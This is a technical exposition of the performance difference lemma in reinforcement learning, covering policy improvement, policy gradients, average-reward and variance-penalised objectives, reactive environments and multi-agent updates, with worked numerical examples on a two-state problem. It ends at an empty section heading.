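The lemma does not reduce the computation needed to compare two policies exactly. Cao derives a version for long-run average reward in *Stochastic Learning and Optimization* and observes that computing a difference with it requires analysing both systems, as evaluating the policies separately would. The formula is useful because it separates the two policies into different factors. Someone who knows only the old policy's values can calculate every one-step gain and knows in advance that no visit has negative weight.

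### Why separate gains do not add up

In the two-state example, the separate gains from Low were 4.21 and 0, but both switches together gained 12.5. The one-step gain from each switch is the same whether or not the agent makes the other, so the difference must come from the visits:

| Change | Discounted visits to Low | Discounted visits to High | Gain from Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in Low only | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5.26 × 0.8 = 4.21 |
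| Stay in High only | 10 | 0 | 0 × 1.3 = 0 |
| Both | 1 | 9 | 1 × 0.8 + 9 × 1.3 = 12.5 |

An agent that only invests keeps returning to Low and investing again, so it collects the advantage of 0.8 about five times. With both changes, the agent invests once, but that investment leads to nine discounted visits to a state where it now gains 1.3 per visit.

The terms in the last row do not measure how much each switch is worth. Staying in High accounts for 11.7 of the 12.5, but an agent that starts in Low gains nothing from it unless the agent also invests. Making the switches one at a time, and recomputing the advantages after the first, gives the same total, but each switch's share depends on the order. If staying in High comes first, it gains 0 and investing then gains all 12.5. If investing comes first, it gains 4.21 and staying in High gains the other 8.29.

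### Improvement with some bad states

The policy improvement theorem follows immediately. If no one-step gain is negative, a sum of the gains with non-negative weights cannot be negative either, whatever the starting state. The theorem is usable because applying it doesn't require knowing how often the new policy visits each state.

With a fixed start state, a round of policy iteration can leave the return unchanged, because the new policy may give zero weight to the states where it differs from the old one. For example, an agent that starts in Low and changes its action only in High gives High zero weight, so its return stays at 10. Wu's argument that the return rises at every round relies on the new policy giving every state a positive weight, which is false in this example. Cao makes the same argument for average reward but rules this case out by assuming that every state keeps recurring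 under every policy.

The lemma also replaces the theorem's sufficient condition with an exact one. From a given start, $J$ rises if and only if the average one-step gain over the new policy's own visits is positive. The new policy can therefore choose badly in some states and still raise $J$, provided it visits them rarely enough or loses little enough there. Its choices in states it never reaches do not affect $J$.

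This explains why changing both actions in the two-state example was an improvement at $\gamma = 0.45$, even though the theorem's condition failed. Investing in Low loses 0.1, but the agent does it only once from Low. It then makes $0.45/0.55 = 0.82$ discounted visits to High and gains 0.4 at each. The total is $-0.1 + 0.82 \times 0.4 = 0.23$. For a general discount factor, the one-step gains are $2\gamma - 1$ in Low and $2\gamma - 0.5$ in High, and the gain from Low works out as

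$$(2\gamma - 1) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}(2\gamma - 0.5) = \frac{2.5\gamma - 1}{1-\gamma}.$$

So the double change pays from Low whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.4, whereas the theorem guarantees it only from 0.5 upwards.

Unlike the theorem's condition, which covers every starting state, the exact condition can hold for one starting state and fail for another. At $\gamma = 0.3$, the same change lowers the expected return by 0.36 when the agent starts in Low and raises it by 0.14 when the agent starts in High. If the starting state is random, the change raises the expected return only when the agent starts in High more than about 71% of the time.

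### How far a policy is from optimal

Putting an optimal policy $\pi^*$ in place of $\pi'$ turns the lemma into a formula for the shortfall of $\pi$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^*}(s)\sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}A^\pi(s,a).$$

The upper bound requires no knowledge of the optimal policy. If no action in any state has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, then $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of optimal from every starting state. In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest advantage under the current policy is 1.3, so the policy's shortfall is at most 13. The actual shortfall is 13 from High and 12.5 from Low.

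The bound needs small advantages in every state. A learner that only tries out its current policy measures advantages in the states that policy visits, but the shortfall depends on advantages in the states the optimal policy visits. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. For example, at $\gamma = 0.45$, starting from Low, the best advantage in each state, averaged over the current policy's visits, is zero. The current policy still falls 0.23 short of the optimum because the optimal policy goes to High.

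Their remedy is to begin training runs from a more even distribution of states, $\mu$. Let $d^\pi_\mu$ be the visit distribution of $\pi$ from that start, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average over it of the best advantage in each state. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^\pi_\mu(s)},$$

where $d^{\pi^*}$ still uses the start that matters in the end. The ratio is infinite if the optimal policy visits a state that training never reaches. Starting runs in every state with some probability keeps it finite, because at least a share $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ of the discounted visits falls on $s$.

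In the example, starting half the runs in each state puts 27.5% of the visits in High. The average best advantage becomes $0.275 \times 0.4 = 0.11$, which shows that $\pi$ can still improve. Starting from Low, the optimal policy spends 45% of its discounted time in High, so the largest ratio is $0.45/0.275 = 1.64$. The bound on the shortfall is then 0.33, and the true shortfall is 0.23.

### Arbitrary value functions and entropy bonuses

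The cancellation along a path never used the fact that $V^\pi$ is the value function of a policy. Any function $V$ of the state would cancel in the same way. Liu, Li and Wei (2025), in *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation*, state the general form, which for a policy $\pi'$ is

$$J(\pi') - \mathbb{E}[V(s_0)] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\big[(T_{\pi'}V)(s) - V(s)\big].$$

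The bracketed term is the Bellman residual of $V$, which is how much the estimate changes after one step of $\pi'$. If $V = V^\pi$, the residuals are the one-step gains $g(s)$, and we recover the lemma. If $V = 0$, they are the expected rewards, and we recover the formula for the return.

Adding the weighted residuals to even a crude guess $V$ gives the correct value. In the two-state example at $\gamma = 0.9$, let $V$ be 20 in both states and let $\pi'$ be the greedy policy. One step of $\pi'$ gives $0 + 18$ from Low, a residual of $-2$, and $2.5 + 18$ from High, a residual of $+0.5$. Starting from Low, the discounted visits are 1 to Low and 9 to High, so the weighted residuals sum to $-2 + 9 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. Adding this to the guess of 20 gives the correct value, 22.5. In general, if every residual is between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, then $V$ is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$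 of the true values of $\pi'$.

Liu and colleagues study an algorithm that improves each policy before it has finished evaluating it. In each round, the algorithm applies the Bellman operator to its value estimate only once, so the estimate is generally not the value function of the current policy. The general lemma, unlike the ordinary one, covers such estimates.

Many learning algorithms also add a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, to keep the agent trying different actions. Each step then pays $r(s,a) - \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s)$, where $\lambda > 0$ sets the size of the bonus, and less probable actions earn more. The average of the bonus in a state is $\lambda$ times the entropy of the policy there. Let $V_\lambda^\pi$ be the state values that include these bonuses and let $Q_\lambda^\pi(s,a)$ be the ordinary reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected $V_\lambda^\pi$ of the next state. The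 matching advantage is

$$A_\lambda^\pi(s,a) = Q_\lambda^\pi(s,a) - \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) - V_\lambda^\pi(s).$$

Applying the general form with $V = V_\lambda^\pi$ gives

$$J_\lambda(\pi') - J_\lambda(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\Big[\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)A_\lambda^\pi(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\log\frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$, which is zero when the two policies agree in $s$ and positive otherwise. It appears because the reward now depends on the policy. The advantage includes the bonus for an action under $\pi$, and the divergence corrects that bonus to the one under $\pi'$.

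In a single choice between rewards of 1 and 2 with $\lambda = 1$, the softmax policy picks the larger reward 73% of the time. Moving to it from equal probabilities gives an average advantage of 0.23 and a divergence of 0.11, so the regularised return rises by 0.12. A policy with a positive average advantage can still lower the regularised return if the divergence subtracted from it is larger.

### The policy gradient theorem and the simulation lemma

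The policy gradient theorem gives the rate at which the return changes as a policy changes smoothly. Let $\pi_\theta$ depend on a parameter $\theta$ and apply the lemma to $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\theta+\delta}$. Dividing by $\delta$ and letting it shrink makes the new policy's visits approach the old policy's, so that

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi_\theta}(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a).$$

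Action values can replace advantages here because the probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting $V^{\pi_\theta}(s)$ from every action value does not change the gradient. Wu derives the theorem this way. Kakade and Langford omit the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ when they print the gradient, but include it in the derivative they take from that gradient.

The lemma is exact for changes of any size, and the gradient is its first-order limit. In the two-state example, suppose the agent starts from Low and follows $\pi_\alpha$, a mixture of the current and greedy policies. The current policy never leaves Low, so the slope of the return at $\alpha = 0$ is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$. The linear estimate of the gain at $\alpha = 0.1$ is therefore 0.8, close to the true 0.85, but for a complete switch it is 8, well below the true 12.5.

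Cao notes that the derivative and the difference formula differ only in which policy's state probabilities they use. Policy iteration therefore moves towards the policy that gives the steepest ascent. Choosing the best action in each state maximises the one-step gain there, and so maximises the slope however often the old policy visits each state.

Both results require the visits and the values to be discounted in the same way. In the proof of the lemma, consecutive values cancel only because the sum uses the same $\gamma$ as $V^\pi$. Wu reports that programs estimating the policy gradient often break this rule by computing discounted action values but omitting the weight $\gamma^t$ when adding up the steps of a run. The estimate then combines long-run average visits with discounted values and is biased, though Wu says the error is not always significant in practice.

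The simulation lemma answers a different question, namely how much a policy's value changes when the environment changes and the policy stays the same. The usual application is a model with estimated rewards $\hat r$ and transition probabilities $\hat P$. Let $\hat V^\pi$ be the values of $\pi$ in the model. Putting $V = \hat V^\pi$ into the general form, with the real environment supplying the visits, gives

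$$V^\pi(s_0) - \hat V^\pi(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\hat V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

Suppose a model of the two-state example incorrectly includes a one-in-ten chance that investing fails and leaves the agent in Low. Under the policy that invests in Low and stays in High, the value of Low is 22.25 in the model and 22.5 in the real environment. The agent invests only once in the real environment, and the model's error at that step is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times (25 - 22.25) = 0.25$, which is the whole difference between the two values.

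In Cao's difference formula, a policy is represented by a transition matrix and a list of rewards, so the formula holds whether these change because the agent chooses differently or because the environment changes. The distinction matters only for improvement, where the agent must be able to choose the better row of the matrix in each state.

### Where the lemma comes from

Authors credit the lemma to different sources. Sun cites only Kakade and Langford's 2002 paper, while Viano and colleagues also cite Ronald Howard's 1960 book. Kakade and Langford call the result only a useful lemma and cite no earlier source for it, although its label in the paper's typesetting file is "performance_difference".

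Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) includes a proof of the properties of policy iteration in its chapter on the method, and this is the most likely basis for the credit. Blackwell soon wrote in *Discrete Dynamic Programming* that Howard's book had solved the discounted problem. The book did not directly continue Bellman's work. Howard (2002) recalled that he was already writing his thesis in 1957 and did not know of Bellman's ideas on policy iteration, though his adviser may have known of them and influenced him indirectly.

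Howard's later paper, *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures* (1964), shows how close his methods were to the difference formula. He starts from an equation linking a system's average reward to the relative values of its states, multiplies it by the system's own long-run state probabilities, and sums over the states. The relative values cancel, leaving the average reward as a weighted average of the earning rates.

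In a 2008 lecture to control engineers, Cao multiplies the corresponding equation for the old policy by the new policy's state probabilities instead. The old relative values no longer cancel, and this leaves the performance difference formula for average reward. Deriving the identity therefore takes little more than the algebra of policy iteration. Kakade and Langford added applications where the improvement theorem gives no guarantee. They applied the identity to policies that choose worse actions in some states, and to the distance between a learned policy and the best one.

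## Conditions on the horizon, the objective and the environment

The policy improvement theorem and the performance difference lemma assume that discounting makes the distant future negligible, that the objective is an expected sum of rewards, and that the environment stays the same when the policy changes. If any of these assumptions fails, a change that passes the one-step test can leave the agent worse off.

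### Waiting forever

The policy improvement theorem can fail when $\gamma = 1$. Suppose a problem has one state, where the agent can either collect a reward of 1, which ends the problem, or wait, which gives no reward and leads back to the same state. The current policy $\pi$ collects at once, so the state has a value of 1. Waiting once and then collecting also has a value of 1, so waiting has an advantage of 0. A policy $\pi'$ that always waits therefore meets the theorem's condition, but it has a value of 0.

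The proof of the theorem compared agents that follow $\pi'$ for $n$ steps and then return to $\pi$. In this example, such an agent waits $n$ times and then collects, so its return $W_n$ is 1 for every $n$. The sequence never decreases, as the proof requires, but its limit is 1, whereas the value of $\pi'$, which waits forever, is 0.

The telescoping sum in the proof of the lemma contains the missing unit. Without discounting, the first $T$ steps of $\pi'$ satisfy

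$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - V^\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[V^\pi(s_T)\big].$$

The last term is the expected return from following the old policy from step $T$ onwards. With discounting, it has weight $\gamma^T$ and vanishes as $T$ grows. In the waiting problem, it stays at 1 however large $T$ is, and the equation becomes $0 - 1 = 0 - 1$.

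Any discounting makes the test reject waiting, because the advantage of waiting becomes $\gamma - 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, each wait loses 0.01 and the horizon factor is 100, so the lemma gives a total loss of 1. The total is the same for every $\gamma$ below 1, even though the loss per step approaches 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Bertsekas (2022), in *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, traces most of the theory of such problems to two properties of the Bellman operator, monotonicity and contraction. The operator for waiting maps every number to itself. It is still monotone but no longer a contraction, so applying it repeatedly leaves the old value at 1 instead of bringing it closer to 0.

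With finitely many states, this kind of failure requires exact ties. If the new policy had a positive one-step gain in a state that it kept revisiting, and no negative gains elsewhere, its average reward per step would be positive and its total reward infinite. With infinitely many states, the failure can occur even when every gain is positive. Suppose the reward for stopping rises with each wait, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. Every wait then has a positive advantage, but an agent that always waits earns nothing.

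*Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) uses a one-state problem of this type to show how ties also disrupt policy iteration. Starting from the policy that waits, the algorithm switches to collecting. Waiting then ties with collecting, so the algorithm may switch back, even though waiting forever earns nothing.

The usual rule of keeping the current action in a tie prevents this, but it can preserve a suboptimal policy in a different version of the problem. Suppose that leaving gives reward $-1$ and waiting gives reward 0. Leaving at once has value $-1$, and so does waiting once and then leaving, so the algorithm keeps the policy that leaves, even though waiting forever has value 0. A policy can therefore be greedy for its own action values without being optimal. Every $V \ge -1$ solves the Bellman optimality equation for this problem, $V = \max(-1,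 V)$.

### Guaranteed termination

Guaranteed termination, like discounting, removes the leftover term. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the agent tries to reach a termination state at the lowest expected total undiscounted cost. Bertsekas and Yu call a policy proper if, from every starting state, it has a positive probability of terminating within $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of nonterminal states.

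Let $\rho$ be the highest probability, over all starting states, that a proper policy is still running after $n$ steps. Since $\rho$ is below 1 and the same bound applies to each further block of $n$ steps, the probability of still running after $kn$ steps is at most $\rho^k$. The leftover term shrinks at the same rate. If $\pi'$ is proper and $V^\pi$ is finite, the lemma becomes

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_s N^{\pi'}(s)\,g(s),$$

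where $N^{\pi'}(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ before termination. The expected number of steps until termination replaces the horizon factor.

We can check this formula on the classical blackmailer's problem, which Bertsekas and Yu use to show what can go wrong with infinitely many actions. At each step the blackmailer demands an amount $u$, above 0 and at most 1, and receives it. The arrangement then ends with probability $u^2$. Always demanding $u$ has value $1/u$. Suppose the current policy always demands 1, so its value is 1. Demanding 1/2 once and then returning to that policy is worth $0.5 + 0.75 \times 1 = 1.25$, a one-step gain of 0.25. A blackmailer who always demands 1/2 makes four demands on average, so the total gain is $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, which matches the increase in value from 1 to 2.

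The greedy change always halves the demand and doubles the value, so policy iteration improves the policy in every round. It never finishes, because no fixed demand is best.

Wu writes that discounted results carry over to undiscounted totals by setting $\gamma = 1$ whenever a terminal state with zero reward is reachable and the total is finite. These conditions are too weak, because the waiting problem satisfies both and is still a counterexample. The new policy must actually reach the terminal state.

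One set of conditions ensures this when policy iteration starts from a proper policy. At least one proper policy must exist, and every improper policy must have infinite cost from some starting state. If a new policy passes the improvement test, the returns $W_n$ cannot fall below the old values. An improper policy's infinite cost would drive $W_n$ towards minus infinity from some state, so the new policy must be proper too.

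Waiting with zero reward violates these conditions. Bertsekas and Yu restore them by subtracting a small amount $\delta$ from the reward at every step. In the original waiting problem, collecting at once is then worth $1 - \delta$ and waiting once first is worth $1 - 2\delta$, so the tie disappears. Their algorithm lowers $\delta$ towards zero over successive rounds. If at least one proper policy exists and the optimal values are finite, the values of its policies converge to the best that proper policies can achieve, which may be lower than the overall optimum. For example, if leaving gives a reward of $-1$ and waiting gives 0, the algorithm converges to leaving, which is worth $-1$, although waiting forever is worth 0.

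### Average reward per step

Some systems, such as a queue that operates around the clock, neither end nor give any natural reason to discount. Their usual objective is the average reward per step,

$$\lambda^\pi(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Its technical name is the gain of the policy, which is a different quantity from the one-step gain $g(s)$. Suppose for now that it is the same from every starting state. The bias then measures how much more or less the agent collects in total when it starts from a particular state, compared with receiving the average at every step:

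$$h^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda^\pi\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

If a policy moves through states in a fixed cycle, this sum may oscillate. Van Roy (2025), in *Value Functions*, avoids the problem by discounting the terms and letting $\gamma$ approach 1. He also approximates the discounted value of state $s$ as $\lambda^\pi/(1-\gamma) + h^\pi(s)$ when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

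The bias takes the place of the state value in the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda^\pi + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h^\pi(s') - h^\pi(s).$$

Summing along a path again cancels all but the first and last bias terms. Dividing by $T$ makes those two negligible, so the argument needs neither discounting nor termination. The average-reward lemma is

$$\lambda^{\pi'} - \lambda^\pi = \sum_s \mu^{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a),$$

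where $\mu^{\pi'}(s)$ is the long-run share of time that $\pi'$ spends in $s$. There is no horizon factor, because the result is a difference per step.

In the two-state example, the current policy stays in Low and harvests in High. Its average reward is 1 from either state, because from High it harvests once and then stays in Low. The bias is 0 in Low and $3 - 1 = 2$ in High. Investing in Low has an advantage of $0 - 1 + 2 - 0 = 1$, and staying in High has an advantage of $2.5 - 1 + 2 - 2 = 1.5$. The corresponding discounted advantages, $2\gamma - 1$ and $2\gamma - 0.5$, converge to these values as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

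The greedy policy invests once and then stays in High forever, so it spends all its long-run time there. The lemma gives a rise of 1.5, from 1 to 2.5. An agent in Low has to invest to get this improvement, but the advantage of investing does not enter the sum because a single step has no effect on a long-run average.

Wu obtains the lemma from the discounted version by multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma$ and letting $\gamma$ approach 1. For the greedy change starting from Low, the multiplication turns the discounted gain into $2.5\gamma - 1$, which tends to 1.5.

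*Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (Hao, Lazic and colleagues, 2021) uses the lemma for ergodic problems, in which every policy can reach every state from every other and does not cycle periodically. The two-state example is not ergodic, since the greedy policy leaves Low and never returns. The lemma still holds there because its proof requires only that the old policy have the same average reward from every starting state. Ergodicity is useful because it limits the size of the action values through the mixing time, which measures how quickly the agent's state becomes nearly independent of the starting state. Bounds on average-reward updates use this limit where discounted ones use the horizon factor.

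### When the average depends on the start

Suppose the current policy stays in both states. Its average reward is 1 from Low and 2.5 from High, and its bias is 0 in both. Investing in state Low raises the average reward from there to 2.5, but subtracting Low's own average gives it a one-step gain of $0 - 1 + 0 - 0 = -1$. This calculation is wrong because the bias in High measures rewards relative to High's average and doesn't account for that average being higher than Low's.

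The discounted advantages show the same effect. Under this policy, investing in Low has a discounted advantage of $(2.5\gamma - 1)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 12.5 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 147.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$. It grows without bound as $\gamma \to 1$, so it cannot converge to a finite average-reward advantage.

Let $g(s)$ be the one-step gain in state $s$, calculated by subtracting that state's own average $\lambda^\pi(s)$ from the reward. The difference from a start $s_0$ then has an extra term:

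$$\lambda^{\pi'}(s_0) - \lambda^\pi(s_0) = \sum_s \mu^{\pi'}(s)\,g(s) + \Big[\sum_s \mu^{\pi'}(s)\,\lambda^\pi(s) - \lambda^\pi(s_0)\Big],$$

where $\mu^{\pi'}$ now also depends on $s_0$. The bracket compares the old policy's average reward in the states where the new policy ends up with its average at the start. For investing from Low, the first sum is 0, because the agent ends up in High and behaves there as before, and the bracket is $2.5 - 1 = 1.5$.

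The improvement test therefore has to compare long-run averages first. Van Roy calculates the expected value of $\lambda^\pi$ in the next state for each action, and uses the immediate reward and the bias only to break ties. An improved policy can thus have a lower bias. When the agent starts to invest, Low's average rises from 1 to 2.5, but its bias falls from 0 to $-2.5$, because the reward on the first step is now 2.5 below the new average.

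Van Roy also states that if such a greedy change leaves the average the same, it cannot lower the bias. The waiting problem is a counterexample. Collecting and waiting both have an average reward of 0, since a single reward of 1 does not change the average over infinitely many steps, and the two actions also tie in the second comparison. A greedy policy may therefore wait forever, which lowers the bias from 1 to 0.

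The statement becomes correct if the agent keeps its current action whenever that action ties for best. If the average reward does not change, the one-step gains must be zero in every state that the new policy keeps revisiting. The agent therefore keeps its old actions in those states, so their bias does not change, and the non-negative gains in the other states cannot lower the bias there.

### Objectives with a variance penalty

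Many decision makers also care about risk, and a common objective is the expected total reward minus $\beta$ times the variance of the total reward. The proof of the improvement theorem does not work for this objective, because the proof relies on computing the value of the future from each state separately and adding it to the reward already earned. Expected values can be added this way, but the variance of a total also depends on the covariance between earlier and later rewards.

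Suppose the agent receives 0 or 2 with equal probability, then reaches a state where it can accept or decline a further reward of 1. Let $\beta = 1$. If the agent accepts only after a 0, its total is 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25, so the objective is $1.5 - 0.25 = 1.25$. If it also starts to accept after a 2, it adds a certain 1 to its future rewards there, so the change passes a one-step test based on their mean and variance. But the total becomes 1 or 3, with mean 2 and variance 1, and the objective falls to $2 - 1 = 1$.

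Before the coin toss, the agent prefers to decline after a 2, but after the toss it prefers to accept. This reversal never happens when the objective is an ordinary sum of rewards, because the later part of an optimal plan remains optimal when the agent reaches it. The best plan in this example also depends on past rewards. An agent that ignores the result of the toss can achieve an objective of at most 1, even if it randomises.

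Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, repair the problem in two steps. They replace the mean inside the variance with a fixed number $y$, which they call a pseudo mean, so that the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R - \beta(R-y)^2\big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward. They also add the reward accumulated so far to the state. For a fixed $y$, the agent then faces an ordinary decision problem, to which the improvement theorem applies.

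With $y = 1.5$ in the coin example, totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 score $-2.25$, 0.75, 1.75 and 0.75. The agent should therefore accept after a 0 and decline after a 2. For any policy, the best choice of $y$ is the policy's mean, and the score then equals the original objective. Xia and Yu's method alternates between improving the policy for the current $y$ and resetting $y$ to the new mean. Neither step can lower the objective, but the method may stop at a local optimum. Each round also takes more computation because the state is larger.

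### A difference formula for per-step variance

Another measure of risk is the long-run variance of the reward at each step. The two measures can differ. A policy that alternates between rewards of 0 and 2 has a per-step variance of 1, but its total over any even number of steps is certain.

*Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance* (Xia, 2020) studies the average reward minus $\beta$ times this variance. The effective reward at each step is then $r - \beta(r - \lambda^\pi)^2$. Since $\lambda^\pi$ depends on the agent's behaviour in every state, changing the action in one state alters the penalised reward in all the others, and the Bellman optimality equation no longer holds.

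Xia deals with this by measuring the new policy's rewards against the old average. The mean squared distance from $\lambda^\pi$ exceeds the new policy's true variance by exactly $(\lambda^{\pi'} - \lambda^\pi)^2$. Let $J_\beta$ be the penalised objective, and let $g_\beta(s)$ be the average-reward one-step gain calculated with rewards $r - \beta(r - \lambda^\pi)^2$, where $\lambda^\pi$ stays at its old value. Then

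$$J_\beta(\pi') - J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_s \mu^{\pi'}(s)\,g_\beta(s) + \beta\big(\lambda^{\pi'} - \lambda^\pi\big)^2.$$

The extra squared term is never negative, so the change cannot lower the objective if no gain $g_\beta(s)$ is negative. The improvement theorem therefore still holds in this form, but the test for optimality does not. A policy can have no improving switch in any state and still be worse than another policy, because the squared term may outweigh negative gains.

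This happens in the two-state example with $\beta = 1$. The current policy ends up in Low, with an average of 1 and no variance, so its objective is 1. Measured against that average, staying in High has a penalised reward of $2.5 - 1.5^2 = 0.25$, so its penalised gain is $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$. The gain from investing in Low is $-4$, so the test rejects both switches. But the policy that makes both switches ends up in High, where it receives 2.5 at every step with no variance, so its objective is 2.5. The formula gives the correct difference, $-0.75 + 1.5^2 = 1.5$.

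The penalty treats a reward of 2.5 as a large deviation from an average of 1, although the average would soon rise to 2.5. Xia proves that policy iteration with this test converges to a local optimum. If every policy has the same average reward, the squared term is zero and the test again identifies the global optimum.

### An environment that reacts

The lemma also assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards are the same under both policies. Suppose that adopting $\pi'$ changes them to $\tilde P$ and $\tilde r$. The general form of the lemma, applied with the old values $V^\pi$ and the visits $\tilde d^{\pi'}$ of the new policy in the changed environment, then gives a difference of

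$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \tilde d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\Big[A^\pi(s,a) + \tilde r(s,a) - r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(\tilde P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

The advantage measures the effect of the agent's own change, and the remaining terms measure the effect of the reaction. Suppose that in the two-state example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, competitors respond to the agent staying in High by crowding in, which reduces the reward there from 2.5 to 1. The greedy policy makes nine discounted visits to High when it starts from Low, so the reaction lowers the return by $9 \times 1.5 = 13.5$. The advantages still add up to 12.5, so the return falls by 1 overall, which no test based on the old environment's advantages could have predicted.

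If the reaction follows a fixed rule, the agent can make it part of the environment by adding to the state whatever the reaction depends on. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard example. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting gives each a higher payoff in that round whatever the other does. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player's payoff is 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. A player that treats the opponent's moves as given will always prefer to defect. If both players learn in this way, their average play can converge only to mutual defection.

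Now suppose that the opponent plays tit for tat, copying the agent's previous move, and let the state be that move. Defecting against a cooperator gives a reward of 1, cooperating against a defector gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent always cooperates, the state after a cooperative move is worth 6 and the state after a defection is worth $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$. Defecting once from the cooperative state is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 5.4 = 5.86$, so its advantage is $-0.14$. With the opponent's moves held fixed, the same defection would appear to gain 0.4. The larger state makes the improvement test reliable again because it accounts for the opponent's response.

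This repair requires an opponent whose rule does not change. Liu and colleagues study opponents who can respond to the whole history of play and change strategy over time. A single deviation can then affect every later round, because it changes the history the opponents respond to. Liu and colleagues measure a player's regret, the shortfall from the best strategy in hindsight, taking those responses into account. Without limits on the opponents' memory and on how much their strategies vary, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round does not approach zero.

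### Two agents changing at once

Even agents with a common goal can undermine each other's improvements. Suppose two agents share a reward that depends on whether each keeps its current action or switches:

| | Agent 2 keeps | Agent 2 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 keeps | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 1 switches | 2 | 0 |

At first both agents keep their actions and receive a reward of 1. Each calculates that switching has an advantage of $+1$ if the other does not switch. If both switch, the reward falls to 0.

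The theorem still holds when the pair is treated as a single decision maker, since the joint action "both switch" has an advantage of $-1$ and fails the test. The mistake is testing each agent's change separately. A single agent can safely make improving switches in several states at once, because it takes only one action per step and each action value correctly describes that step. Two agents act in the same step, so the value one agent calculates for its action is wrong if the other also switches.

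Updating the agents in sequence solves this problem. Agent 1 switches first, and agent 2 then evaluates its actions on the assumption that agent 1 has switched. Switching would now lower the reward from 2 to 0, so agent 2 keeps its action and the pair receives 2. The method works in general because the joint advantage splits into one term per agent,

$$A^\pi(s,a_1,a_2) = A_1^\pi(s,a_1) + A_2^\pi(s,a_2 \mid a_1).$$

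The first term is the gain from agent 1's action when agent 2 follows its old policy, and the second is the further gain from agent 2's action given agent 1's. When both agents switch, the terms are $+1$ and $-2$. If every agent chooses an action with a nonnegative term, the joint one-step gain is also nonnegative, and the improvement theorem applies to the whole group. Choosing actions this way also takes less computation than searching over joint actions. With $m$ agents and $k$ actions each, it compares $mk$ options in each state instead of $k^m$.

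However, sequential updates can stop before they reach the best joint policy. If the shared reward were 1 when neither agent switches, 0 when only one does and 3 when both do, neither agent would switch on its own, so the pair would never get the reward of 3.

Small simultaneous changes are another way to limit the damage. With the payoffs in the table, suppose each agent independently switches with probability $\alpha$. The expected reward is

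$$(1-\alpha)^2 \times 1 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha) \times 2 = 1 + 2\alpha - 3\alpha^2.$$

The term $2\alpha$ is the sum of the two separate gains, and $-3\alpha^2$ comes from the chance that both switch. Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 2/3 therefore improves on the original reward of 1, and the best choice, 1/3, raises it to 1.33.

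## Policies that must act alike in different states

The greedy policy satisfies the improvement theorem's condition because it picks the best action in each state separately. Many agents cannot choose separately in every state. A robot's sensors may give the same reading in two different places, so its policy must act the same way in both. A neural network may compute the action probabilities for all states from shared parameters, so adjusting them for one state changes the behaviour in others. The performance difference lemma still holds, since it covers any two policies, but under these constraints a greedy step can make the policy worse even when every action value is exact.

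### When Low and High look the same

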